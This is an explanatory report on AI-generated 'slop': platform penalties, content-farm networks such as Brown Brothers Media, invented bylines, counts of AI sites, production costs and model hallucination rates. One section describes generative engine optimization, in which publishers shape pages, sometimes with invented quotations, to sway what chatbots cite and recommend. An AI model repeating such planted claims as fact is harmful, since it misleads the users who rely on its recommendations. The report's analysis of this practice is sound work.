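In December 2026 YouTube went further and stopped paying for AI-generated music (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*). YouTube said it wanted to connect fans with "high-quality music made by humans". Google's search rule depends on why a page was made, regardless of how, so the same parent company now applies different tests to search and music.

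Meta's main rule, announced in July 2025, penalizes copying. Facebook accounts that repeatedly reposted other people's videos, photos or text would reach fewer people and lose access to its payment programs. The rule is better suited to the clickbait farms of the 2010s, which reposted whatever had already succeeded, than to AI slop, because an image generator can produce thousands of pictures that match nothing posted before. Li and Banks quote a Facebook vice president, Jagjit Chawla, as saying that the company treats slop the same as content made by people and shows users more of it if they like it.

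Spotify removed 75 million "spammy" tracks in the year to September 2025. Li and Banks describe these as AI-generated, though Spotify's figure was for spam in general. A rise in removals can mean that the filter improved or that people uploaded more spam, and the count excludes any spam the filter missed.

In July 2026, LinkedIn began testing a "seems like AI slop" option for reporting posts and removed some of its own AI-writing features (Bell, 2026, *LinkedIn is testing a 'seems like AI slop' reporting tool*). Within two weeks, over a million people had used the option. LinkedIn said that these reports, together with changes to its detection systems, had cut views of content it classified as slop by 40%. It also said it had safeguards to stop people from using reports to unfairly target rivals.

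TechRadar's *Over a million people have clicked LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button* reports that its writer's own feed was still "pretty full of it". This and LinkedIn's 40% figure could both be accurate, because the figure covers only posts that LinkedIn's system recognizes as slop. When people learn to avoid detection, their posts stay in the feed but are no longer counted.

Most of these companies also encourage the material they penalize, so a penalty has to outweigh a reward from the same platform. Google has built its video generator into YouTube Shorts, and Li and Banks note that TikTok, which labels AI-generated videos, pays creators largely for going viral.

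### Did the junk disappear or move?

Penalties have repeatedly cut the audience of particular publishers, but there is no good evidence that any of them reduced the total amount of low-quality content for long. There are several signs that publishers went elsewhere. Mahalo moved from search to video, Australian outlets moved from Facebook toward Google, and clickbait flourished in social feeds soon after Panda made search less profitable. Readers were moving to Facebook in those years anyway, so Panda may have had little to do with the growth of clickbait there.

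Falling production costs also weaken penalties. At $5 per 1,000 views, a $15 article that gets 10,000 views makes a profit of $35. If a penalty removes three-quarters of its readers, it brings in $12.50, less than it cost, so the publisher has a reason to stop. A page that cost five cents would still make a profit of $12.45 after the same penalty. Even if it lost 99% of its readers, the remaining 100 views would bring in 50 cents, ten times what it cost. To deter such a publisher, a platform has to catch nearly everything or withhold the advertising money. YouTube's rules and Google's advertising ban are therefore more promising than demotion, although a publisher can still open another channel or site.

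Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Researchers could draw a random sample of search results or feed posts every few months, before and after each penalty, and have people rate them using one fixed definition of low quality. They could also follow the same publishers across search, social media and video to see where the penalized ones go. A platform could get stronger evidence by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old ranking for a few months and comparing what they see with what other users see. Platforms routinely run such tests to learn whether a change keeps people on the site.

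## Who makes AI slop now, and how much of it is there?

In September 2026, two and a half years after Google introduced its rule against mass-produced pages, the technology news site Futurism described a company that was publishing thousands of AI-generated articles and apparently getting most of its readers from Google.

### Brown Brothers Media

Three brothers from Australia, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, run the company, Brown Brothers Media. According to *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026), it buys publications with an established name in a field such as space travel, parenting or business and then floods them with AI-generated text. Harrison Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of articles a month across the network.

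The Browns started in the early 2020s with a small group of sites, several of which they had founded. They bought more sites as they automated more of the writing, according to *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). AV Club's *Read This*, a summary of the investigation, reports that the brothers had moved to Vietnam, where wages and living costs were low, and used gig workers there and in countries such as the Philippines to write cheap articles until AI could do it. Press Gazette's *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases, reports that dozens of writers were laid off. In September 2024 Justin Brown posted a video telling writers to be "scared right now" about AI. Former insiders told Futurism that his company had fired a large share of its own writers a few months earlier.

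Demand Media had also bought an existing site, eHow, and filled it with cheap articles. An established name is useful because readers already recognize it and it already appears in search results. Brown describes the purchases more favorably in *Expanding Our Network*: "We do not buy sites to strip them for parts." Maggie Ortlieb, who founded the plant-based lifestyle magazine VegOut and sold it after about ten years, said the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

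In a 2025 press release, Brown Brothers Media claimed more than 50 million pageviews a month. At $5 per 1,000 views, that would bring in $250,000 a month. Outsiders can't easily check the claim, but if it's right, the network had more pageviews than NPR and nearly as many as The Washington Post. In a later post, Brown claimed more than 40 million readers a month. If both figures are roughly accurate, the average reader opened little more than one page, as one would expect of people who follow a link and leave.

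One of the network's biggest sites was Space Daily, which had covered space for over three decades and was getting an estimated ten million views a month. Tangermann (2026), in *A Highly Trafficked Space News Site Invented a Fake NASA Engineer*, found that two of its writers did not exist. The site presented "Dr. Katherine Chen" as a former NASA engineer with fifteen years' experience designing deep-space systems, and "Dr. James Whitfield" as a medical researcher at the European Space Agency. The agency told Futurism it had no record of Whitfield working there.

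Justin Brown admitted that before May 2026 his company had used bylines "that did not identify real people", some with false credentials. "That was wrong," he told Futurism. He said the company stopped using them that May, began removing or correcting the older articles, and published editorial standards. Futurism reports that the mass deletions began after its reporters started investigating. Both accounts could be true, because the investigation took months.

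In an undated post, *Investing in Editorial Quality Across Our Network*, Brown describes the company's writers as "real people with real expertise in their subject areas". If he wrote that before May 2026, it was untrue of at least some of them.

Brown Brothers Media's *Editorial Guidelines*, dated May 2026, acknowledge that AI helps with drafting and promise that human editors review, fact-check and approve every article. Brown's post on the acquisitions says the whole team is a little over 25 people, including designers and developers. If ten of them are editors and the network publishes 5,000 articles a month, each editor has to approve about 24 articles per working day, or one every 20 minutes. Jessanne Collins, who copy-edited how-to articles for Demand Media, needed at least half an hour for each.

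Brown Brothers Media also permits some invented authors. A separate statement of its editorial framework allows a pen name to be an "editorial device" for personal essays if the byline page discloses this. Readers who don't open that page may believe that the essay describes a real person's life.

Before the investigation, the network's articles often filled the top of the "For You" tab in Google News. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes very long, emotionally manipulative headlines and many slight variations on the same story, which crowded out real journalism. Google gave Futurism only a generic comment at first. Madata.GR's *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), a Greek report on the case, recounts that about two weeks after the story appeared, the sites had vanished from Google News, and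 even a search for their exact names no longer found them. The timing suggests that Google acted because of the publicity. By September 30 the company had stopped publishing, at least temporarily.

On October 19 Silicon Canals, the network's European technology site, updated its standards page. According to the page, AI "may produce much of an initial draft", and the byline names a real person who approved the article for publication and takes responsibility for it, but did not necessarily write it.

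### Local news and invented experts

Brown Brothers Media mostly made up its authors. Some local news sites have used the names of real reporters who left years ago.

Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site, spent months watching a group of sites once connected to local newspapers. *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* (Binswanger and Comber-Wilen, 2026) found that one of them, centraljersey.com, credited at least three journalists with articles they had not written, next to photographs of other people. Steven Bassin, a sports reporter who had left almost four years earlier, found his name on a new article about the soccer player Lionel Messi. The site credited Andrew Martins, who had not written for it since 2018, with a July 2026 article about a fall in the stock market. A third journalist, Mark Rosman, is an older white man, but the photograph on his page showed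 a younger Black man.

The reporters were certain they hadn't written the articles, but they didn't know who or what had. Billy Penn put the use of AI as a question in its headline. Journatic's "Chad King" had no reputation to lose, but Martins was looking for a job when he found articles under his name that he hadn't written. Most of his own work, including his award-winning articles, had disappeared from the site.

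Other operators publish AI-generated local news without using a defunct newspaper. *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (Howard, 2026) describes Prism News, a network that uses AI to rewrite local newsrooms' stories in northern Michigan. In Greater Boston, South Shore News uses AI to cover municipal meetings in 19 communities and charges readers a subscription. *How to fight back against AI-generated local news and pink slime* (Kennedy, 2026) reports a sudden increase in such outlets around Boston in the month or two before November 2026. Unlike sites that depend on advertising, South Shore News has to persuade readers to keep paying.

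Some sites may not need to make money from readers. In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode received an email from a "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter for The Wire by Acutus. The email offered only a written interview, with loaded questions, and gave the title of an article that supposedly did not exist yet. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies, traced the site to a public relations firm, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

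Over two months in 2026, a site called News-USA Today quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. The articles covered subjects as varied as police cameras and an Alabama family's missing son. Josh Richman of the EFF describes the case in a post in Techdirt's *slop journalism* archive. The EFF wrote to the site's listed contacts and got no answer. On June 9 the site quoted a sixth invented person, whom it identified as the EFF's executive director.

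Richman doesn't claim to know how the site produces its articles. A person could have made up the quotations, but a language model is a likely source. One of the five imaginary experts was called Sarah Chen, a name language models are known to use often in fiction, and Space Daily's imaginary engineer had the same surname.

### AI text at established publications

Well-known publications were among the first caught publishing AI slop. The technology site CNET began running AI-drafted articles on personal finance in November 2022 and had to correct 41 of the first 77. Techdirt reported that Wikipedia's editors later stopped rating CNET as "generally reliable".

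In November 2023 Futurism revealed that Sports Illustrated's website had run product reviews by authors who did not exist. The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said an outside company had supplied the reviews and assured it that people wrote them. Tom Rosenstiel, who teaches journalism ethics, told Fortune (2023) that experimenting with AI was fine and that the mistake was "in trying to hide it, and in doing it poorly". The Arena Group has since renamed itself Paradium.AI and gone "all in" on AI. *The Company That Published Fake Journalists in Sports Illustrated is Collapsing Dramatically* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company announced heavy third-quarter losses in November 2026.

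These cases came to light because somebody became suspicious. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) looked more systematically in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,000 articles that 1,500 US newspapers published online in the summer of 2025 and ran them through a detector made by Pangram Labs, which estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a text. It flagged about 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The share was higher at small local papers than at large national ones, and it varied a good deal by owner and subject.

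The researchers also examined 45,000 opinion pieces from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. These were 6.4 times as likely to contain AI-generated text as news articles from the same papers. Outside contributors write many opinion pieces, and editors can't easily see how they draft them.

Readers are rarely told that AI was used. When the researchers read 100 of the flagged articles by hand, they found a disclosure in only five. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

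Two of the study's authors founded Pangram Labs, so they have a commercial interest in the detector's reputation. The study also measures AI use rather than quality. A weather report that an editor generated from official data and then checked would count toward the 9%, but it isn't slop by Simon Willison's test of "unrequested and unreviewed".

Disclosure may become even rarer. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Top WSJ Editor Approves AI-Assisted Writing* that in August 2026 The Wall Street Journal allowed its opinion authors to write with AI without telling readers.

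Experienced journalists have also published AI errors under their own names. Vandermeersch, a journalist at the European publisher Mediahuis, used AI to summarize reports for his Substack newsletter and trusted the summaries. Columbia Journalism Review, whose writer was among the people misquoted, reported that 15 of his 53 posts contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations. Harrison Dupré confirmed that the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article with invented quotations and dismissed its senior AI reporter.

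### How many AI content farms are there?

Three counts of AI-filled sites differ widely. NewsGuard (2026), which rates news sites and sells its data to advertisers, keeps a list of what it calls AI content farms. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes the work of the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who has been collecting French-language examples since early 2024, when Google Alerts began sending him to news sites he had never heard of. The site-analysis company Deepsee.io gave the third count to Digiday.

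| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | AI-written news and information sites that hide it | 3,006 in March 2026 |
| Manach | AI-written news sites in French | More than 15,000 by July 2026 |
| Deepsee.io | New slop sites of any kind | At least 10,000 a month in 2025 |

Manach's total for one language is five times the size of NewsGuard's entire list, most likely because NewsGuard is stricter. It lists a site only if a substantial portion of the content is AI-generated, the site doesn't clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. A farm that adds a clear notice about AI therefore no longer qualifies, however poor its articles are. Pangram's detector finds the candidates, and NewsGuard's analysts then check them and remove mistakes, which makes the list more reliable but shorter.

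NewsGuard estimates that its list is growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. The list "more than doubled" in the year to March 2026, which means it gained an average of between 125 and 250 sites a month. Farms are probably multiplying much faster now, and the new automated detector is probably also finding farms that already existed. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, gave the total as 3,006 on March 17. If the list has grown at the estimated rate since then, it would contain roughly 5,600 to 7,300 sites by early December.

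A count of sites can also exaggerate the number of people involved. Manach found that fewer than 300 operators run most of the French sites, in large interlinked networks. If they ran all 15,000, they would average more than 50 each. Many of the articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, or AI paraphrases of work by real journalists.

AI slop can also have a political motive. NewsGuard has linked 358 of the 3,006 sites it tracks, or 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation that imitates local newspapers in the United States and Europe.

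### Is half the web now written by AI?

The most widely repeated estimate is that AI writes about half of all new articles in English. It comes from *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the search-marketing firm Graphite.

Graphite took 65,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It counted an article as AI-generated if a detector made by the software company Surfer attributed more than half of the text to a language model. The AI share rose quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, leveled off at around half from May 2024, and slightly exceeded the human share that November.

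Graphite tested the detector in both directions. Of the articles published before ChatGPT, which it assumed people had written, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2%. Of about 6,000 articles that Graphite generated with the model GPT-4o, the detector missed 0.6%. One can use these rates to correct the headline figure:

true share = (measured share − false alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

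If the detector flags 50% of articles, correcting for Graphite's own error rates gives a true share of (0.50 − 0.042) ÷ (1 − 0.006 − 0.042), or about 48%.

The miss rate is the less reliable of the two, because Graphite measured it on unedited text from a single model, while publishers use many models and often edit the output. If the detector actually misses 20% of AI articles, the same calculation gives a true share of 60%. But the sample could also overstate the AI share, because it leaves out publishers that block Common Crawl, which are often established ones with human writers.

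So "about half" is a reasonable estimate for the articles in this archive up to May 2025. It doesn't measure slop, because it includes competent AI-assisted articles and excludes bad human-written ones.

### Pages published and pages read

Graphite's sample gives a page that nobody opens the same weight as one with a million readers, so its share of published articles can be very different from the share of what people read.

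Graphite also classed 14% of the articles that appeared in Google's search results as AI-generated and 86% as human-written. If the two kinds are about equally common on the web, a human-written article was roughly six times as likely to appear in the results. Google may recognize and demote AI text, or it may favor established sites, most of which still use human writers. These figures don't cover feeds such as Google Discover, where Brown Brothers Media found many of its readers.

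Advertising data come closer to measuring what people actually read. DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising, counts the ad requests that pages make when they load, one for each advertising space. It counted 184 million requests from AI slop pages in January 2026 and 834 million in September, about four and a half times as many, according to *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026).

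Unlike a count of sites, this figure rises only when something loads the pages. A page with ten advertising spaces makes ten requests per visit, and some visits come from automated programs, so the figure doesn't measure readership. If the average slop page has five spaces, 834 million requests amount to about 167 million pageviews. Brown Brothers Media alone claimed 50 million a month in 2025, which would be 30% of that total. Unless the Browns exaggerated their traffic, DoubleVerify probably sees only part of the market or classifies fewer sites as slop than Futurism would.

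The growth rate is more informative than the level if DoubleVerify used the same definition throughout. The company published its figures without describing its method, so an improved detector could account for some of the rise. DoubleVerify also found that the number of slop sites rose more than fivefold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while traffic to them quadrupled. The average site was therefore getting at least 20% fewer visits than a year earlier.

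Advertisers often pay for AI content farms without knowing it, because automated auctions place their ads. In October 2025 a farm called "News 24" falsely reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to stop sponsoring the Super Bowl over a performance by the rapper Bad Bunny. Coca-Cola isn't a Super Bowl sponsor. NewsGuard found ads for Expedia, AT&T and several other large brands on the page. In an earlier two-month check, it had found ads for 141 major brands on AI content farms.

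In August 2025 Deepsee.io analyzed about 20,000 sites and flagged 70% of them as content farms. On those farms, 67% of the content was AI-generated. Only 54% of the farms sought ads through the automated market. The others, more than 6,000, presumably made money another way or had not started making any yet.

### Writing for chatbots

Some people now publish pages to influence what chatbots recommend. Marketers call this generative engine optimization (GEO), by analogy with search-engine optimization.

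When someone asks a chatbot for the best budget hotel in Lisbon, it often searches the web, writes an answer based on a handful of pages and cites some of them as sources. A hotel that wants to be in the answer can try to get its name onto those pages. It might publish its own list of the best hotels, or pay someone with a network of sites to publish twenty such lists.

The term "generative engine optimization" comes from *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization* (2024), by Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues. They assembled 10,000 queries, had a language model answer each from a few web pages, and measured how much of the answer came from each page and how early it appeared. They then rewrote one page at a time to see whether it became more prominent. The best methods were adding quotations, statistics and citations of sources, which raised a page's visibility by up to 40%. Stuffing a page with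 keywords, an old trick for search engines, did little or no good.

Low-ranked pages gained most. When the researchers added citations, a page in fifth place in the search results became more than twice as visible in the answer, while the page in first place lost about 30% on average. That could help a content farm as well as a small, honest site compete with a famous one.

Real quotations and statistics make an article better, so in principle this kind of optimization could improve the web. But inventing a quotation costs a publisher much less than obtaining one, and a chatbot that reads only the page may not be able to distinguish invented quotations from real ones. News-USA Today's articles quote imaginary EFF experts, although nobody has shown that the site invented them to optimize its articles in this way.

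Flynn and Fischer link the growth in slop sites to competition among brands and publishers to influence what chatbots recommend. Jordaan reports that the French farms rewrite real journalism partly to be found by AI search. Neither gives figures for how many sites exist mainly for this purpose. Most operators have no reason to choose a single purpose, because the same page can attract a reader, show an advertisement and supply text to a chatbot.

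Graphite checked the articles that ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity cited in their answers and classed 18% as AI-generated. That is slightly more than the 14% it found in Google's results and far less than the AI share of published articles.

A page that a chatbot cites can affect people who never open it. For example, a hotel owner might pay $20 for a page that gets no visitors. The page would earn nothing from advertising and look like a failure in DoubleVerify's data, but the owner may well be satisfied if a chatbot repeats its claim to 1,000 travelers and one of them books a $200 room.

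## What did language models change in cost, error and copying?

A language model can write a page aimed at chatbots for a few cents or less, so someone who sells that page to a hotel owner for $20 can keep nearly all of the money.

Companies charge for language models by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. In November 2026, OpenAI's top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a report by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Meta's Muse Ember cost 10 cents and 50 cents (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026).

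Suppose a publisher gives a model 2,000 tokens to read, consisting of somebody else's article and some instructions, and gets back a 750-word article of about 1,000 tokens. With Sol, this costs:

(2,000 × $2 + 1,000 × $10) ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.014

The table compares this with what Demand Media paid its freelancers and Journatic paid its workers in the Philippines, assuming every article earns $5 per 1,000 views.

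| Who or what writes the article | Cost of the writing | Views needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand Media freelancer | $15 | 3,000 |
| Journatic worker | $0.35 | 70 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.056 | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $0.014 | 3 |
| Muse Ember | $0.0007 | 1 (enough for seven articles) |

Outsourcing had already achieved most of the dollar savings. Replacing the freelancer with the Journatic worker saves $14.65, and replacing that worker with Sol saves another 34 cents. But Journatic's workers mostly arranged existing records, while a model can write the whole article on almost any subject.

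Models can also reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for those tokens too. If Astra produced 9,000 tokens of reasoning first, the article would cost about 42 cents, more than Journatic paid its worker, though a routine rewrite doesn't need that much reasoning.

### Which topics now pay

Demand Media could profit from articles on narrow subjects only if people kept searching for them for years. Suppose a page about parking near a small-town clinic gets 200 views before it goes out of date. It brings in $1, so an article that cost $15 loses $14, while Sol's, which cost just over a cent, makes almost 99 cents.

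Subjects that advertisers avoid can also be profitable. If a "history of" page earns only 50 cents per 1,000 views, a freelancer's article needs 30,000 views to cover its cost, and Sol's needs 28.

The biggest change may be in news. Demand Media avoided news partly because it goes out of date so quickly, but a rewrite that costs 1.4 cents can pay for itself within minutes.

A publisher also has less reason to forecast a page's earnings, because it is now cheaper to publish the page and see what it earns. Demand Media paid a proofreader eight cents to turn a search term into a title, which is more than Astra charges for the whole article in the table.

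### The costs that remain

In June 2024 a reporter at 404 Media, a technology news site with a staff of four, tried to replace himself with a website that would automatically rewrite other outlets' stories. The site cost him $365.63. A freelancer in Turkey, Mohamed Sawah, charged $250 to set it up, a domain name and a year's hosting cost $59.88, and a plug-in that collects articles from other sites cost $42. Taxes and fees made up the rest.

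The site, Prototype.Press, published 53 articles on June 17, ranging from a guide to internet providers in South Dakota to a rewrite of a story the reporter had published that day. At that pace it would publish about 19,000 articles a year, so the setup would cost roughly two cents an article, slightly more than Sol would charge for the writing.

Finding readers is harder. Prototype.Press had almost no readers in its short life, and it would have needed about 73,000 views at $5 per 1,000 to recover its setup cost. AJ Kohn, a search consultant, told 404 Media that Google usually catches such sites, but that one could easily get 500,000 clicks first. He estimated that some sites earn $20 per 1,000 views, so 500,000 would bring in $10,000. At $5 per 1,000, they would bring in $2,500, enough to set up almost seven such sites. A publisher could roughly break even if Google caught six out of seven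 before they had any readers.

Checking is now by far the largest cost for anyone who still does it. Shaib and colleagues paid professional copy editors $35 to $45 an hour to look for signs of slop, and each news article took 10 to 15 minutes. That is about $6 to $11 an article, at least 400 times the cost of generating one with Sol. At Demand Media, by contrast, the copy editor's $2.50 was a sixth of the writer's fee. Shaib and colleagues also found that even capable reasoning models failed to identify slop reliably, so a publisher can't yet hand all of this work to a second model.

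Falling prices will widen the gap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. They used tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess, and they warn that their numbers are not exact. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. A reader called Mira, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argued that the full price of finished work includes retries and "the human who signs off", and would fall much more slowly.

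Cheaper models will barely affect the profit on a rewrite, because a 13-fold fall in Sol's price would save only 1.3 cents an article. The fall matters more for quality, because at the same rate, the cost of an Astra article written with long reasoning would drop from 42 cents to about three within a year. Even a publisher that cares only about cost could then afford much better writing.

### Relayed rumors and invented details

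A rumor normally has a source that somebody can find. The story about stolen Libyan airliners, for example, could be traced to a single news report.

When a model invents a detail, there is no earlier version to find, so a checker has to show that something doesn't exist. That is why Futurism asked the European Space Agency whether it had ever employed a Dr. James Whitfield. Invented details also vary more than copied ones. The 19 stories that followed the airliner report repeated one claim, so one good correction could refute them all, but a model that writes 19 articles can put a different false detail in each.

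A language model can even invent sources for its claims. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) quotes a professional fact-checker who complained that language models "make up arguments and non-existent URLs" to support a verdict. Readers who see a web address may assume that somebody has looked at the page.

After publication, an invented claim can become a relayed one. If a second site rewrites an article that quotes an imaginary expert, the quotation it repeats has a traceable source, but that source is only the first site.

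Human writers also invent things, as the freelancer who wrote about a high-school pitcher for the Chicago Tribune did, but they know they are doing it, and an editor can ask them about it.

*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) notes that few studies have directly addressed the ordinary factual errors people make, and it uses newspapers' published corrections to identify the common types. Scott Maier found that newspapers leave most of their errors uncorrected, so corrections are a limited guide.

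### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions on a broad range of topics and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ questions not answered correctly

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026)). In November, Artificial Analysis measured 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for Sol.

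The rate doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong, because it leaves out every question the model gets right. For some models, the published accuracy figures make it possible to work out roughly how many answers in 100 are wrong:

| Model | Right answers per 100 | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11% | 5 |
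| Muse Ember | 21 | 17% | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35 | About 35% | 23 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | More than 58 | 59% | Fewer than 25 |

Astra answers more questions correctly than Carbon but may give five times as many wrong answers, because it guesses where Carbon declines. More expensive models are not necessarily more cautious. Muse Ember costs about an eightieth as much as Astra and answers far fewer questions correctly, yet it guesses much less often, mainly because it declines 64% of the questions. A publisher's choice of model could therefore greatly affect the number of invented details, and the publisher couldn't predict that effect from the models' prices.

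The test measures how well models recall facts, so it doesn't give an error rate for articles. A model rewriting a news story is given the facts, and one writing without a source can leave out details it can't recall. The risk of error rises when the instructions require something the model can't obtain, such as a new quotation from an expert.

### A current model or a hurried freelancer?

A current model would probably make fewer errors than a hurried freelancer on well-documented subjects. The Demand Media writer who feared that her gin recipe would poison people was working fast on a subject she didn't know. A model has at least been trained on a good deal of text about distilling, and writing several articles an hour doesn't make it less accurate.

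Language models are also well suited to rewriting. The 404 Media reporter found no factual errors in the articles on Prototype.Press, some of which were based on his own stories, though the model behind them was not among the most advanced even in 2024. He did find other faults. For example, ChatGPT ended one rewrite with a paragraph about the "complex nature of AI technology" and the need for responsible use, which his original did not discuss.

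A model can still get things wrong when it has the source, as the invented quotations in Vandermeersch's newsletter showed. The freelancer also keeps an advantage when nobody has written the facts down yet. A freelancer can phone a school principal to find out what happened at the school, while a model that can't contact the principal has to leave the answer out or make it up.

Direct comparisons of human and AI writers are scarce. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared the two as writers of Community Notes, the short corrections that users of X attach to misleading posts. The AI-written notes were much longer and cited sources with better ratings for credibility and factual reporting. Human writers cited social media posts more often, and the two groups cited Wikipedia about equally often. These results are evidence of better sourcing but not necessarily of greater accuracy, since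 a note can misreport a good source. The human writers were also users of X rather than freelancers working quickly for $15, so the results may not apply to that kind of work.

A better test would be to give the same Demand Media titles to freelancers paid $15 an article and to several current models, then have experts check both sets of articles without knowing who wrote them.

### How paraphrase defeats text-matching

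The Twitter users who exposed Benny Johnson searched for his exact phrases, and the program that Cagé and colleagues used on French news counted only identical passages of at least 100 characters. Both methods detect copying only if the copier keeps the original wording.

One of the 404 Media stories that Prototype.Press took had the headline "AI Images in Google Search Results Have Opened a Portal to Hell". ChatGPT changed this to "AI-generated images in Google Search Results have provided access to an alternate reality". Six consecutive words still match, but they contain only 36 characters, so the French program would not have counted them as copied. Another headline, "Users 'Jailbreak' AI Video Generator to Make Porn", became "AI Video Generator Hacked by Users to Produce Pornographic Content", which has only three consecutive words in common with the original.

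The plug-in behind Prototype.Press has been on sale since 2011. Its users once relied on article-spinning software for this step, but ChatGPT now does it in fluent English.

Part of the French method might still work. The study's other program grouped articles by the words they used, whatever the order, so it would probably group a paraphrase with its original. But two reporters who attend the same press conference also use many of the same words, and the program couldn't distinguish this from copying. A repeat of the study today could measure a higher share of original text even if outlets were doing less reporting.

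Other traces of copying can survive a rewrite. Several articles on Prototype.Press mentioned discoveries by "the author", meaning the 404 Media reporter, but didn't name or link to the reporter. A rewrite may also contain a fact that only one outlet had, or appear within hours of the original. Pictures can be easier to match than words. Sawah advised taking them from the same sites as the articles because generating new ones would cost more. The clearest proof was on Prototype.Press's private dashboard, which listed 404 Media, Wired, Forbes, CNET and The Verge as its five sources.

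Outsiders can't see a dashboard, and a publisher can easily remove the other traces, for example by telling the model never to mention an author. The remaining evidence is often strong enough to make an editor suspicious, but weaker than the word-for-word matches that got Johnson fired.

Muhammad Atef, who developed the plug-in, told 404 Media that search engines can identify the original and that a copy rarely outranks it. He has an interest in saying so, but Kohn mostly agreed. If they are right, paraphrasing hides copying better from editors and researchers than from Google.

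### Fewer people who know

Earlier operations needed many people to produce articles, and some of them spoke publicly about the work's problems. Ryan Smith edited Journatic's articles before he took his concerns to the radio, and Demand Media's freelancers told reporters that their own work was "crap". At Prototype.Press, nobody had to read an article before it was published, and the reporter noticed the stray references to "the author" only because he went back and looked.

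Responsibility is also harder to assign when there is no writer. Atef said that users of his plug-in were responsible for where they got their content. Sawah said he always advised clients to credit their sources. Fiverr, the marketplace where Sawah sells his services, said its freelancers had to respect copyright and that it allowed automated blogs because many have legitimate uses.

Some insiders still talk to reporters, as they did to Futurism about Brown Brothers Media, but that company had employed many writers before it automated their work. A publisher that uses a language model from the start has no laid-off writers who could talk to reporters.

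Other recent cases came to light because outsiders noticed something false, such as the false use of their own bylines. Smith could describe Journatic's methods from experience, but outsiders like Billy Penn's reporters often can't find out how the articles were made. These are only a few cases, and they exclude operations that nobody exposed.

### Competing for limited attention

People have limited time to read, watch and listen. *Dream machine* (2026) points out that the music service Deezer receives 75,000 AI-generated tracks a day, while its listeners have no more waking hours than they had in 2016. If each track lasts three minutes, playing one day's tracks nonstop would take 156 days.

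Economists often describe competition for a fixed prize as a Tullock contest, in which each contestant's share of the prize depends on their share of the total effort. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) discusses an earlier study that set human creators against an AI system in a contest of this kind. A simple version for articles is:

views of one article = total views × its appeal ÷ combined appeal of all articles

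Suppose a subject attracts 1 million views a month, worth $5,000, and freelancers supply 100 articles at $15 each. Each article gets 10,000 views and earns $50. If publishers add 900 equally popular machine-written articles, each article earns $5, and the freelancers' articles lose money because they cost $15 each.

Greater appeal would keep freelance articles profitable for longer, but not indefinitely. In Graphite's data, human-written articles were about six times as likely as AI-generated ones to appear in Google's results. If each of the 100 freelance articles has six times the appeal of a machine-written one, it still earns $20 after the 900 machine-written articles arrive. It stops being profitable once there are 1,400 of them. Publishers using Sol could keep adding articles until there were about 357,000, because each one costs them 1.4 cents.

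This calculation assumes that every new page takes readers from all the others, but a page that Google ranks low enough takes none. Slop sites also compete with one another, which may be why DoubleVerify found that their number grew faster than their traffic.

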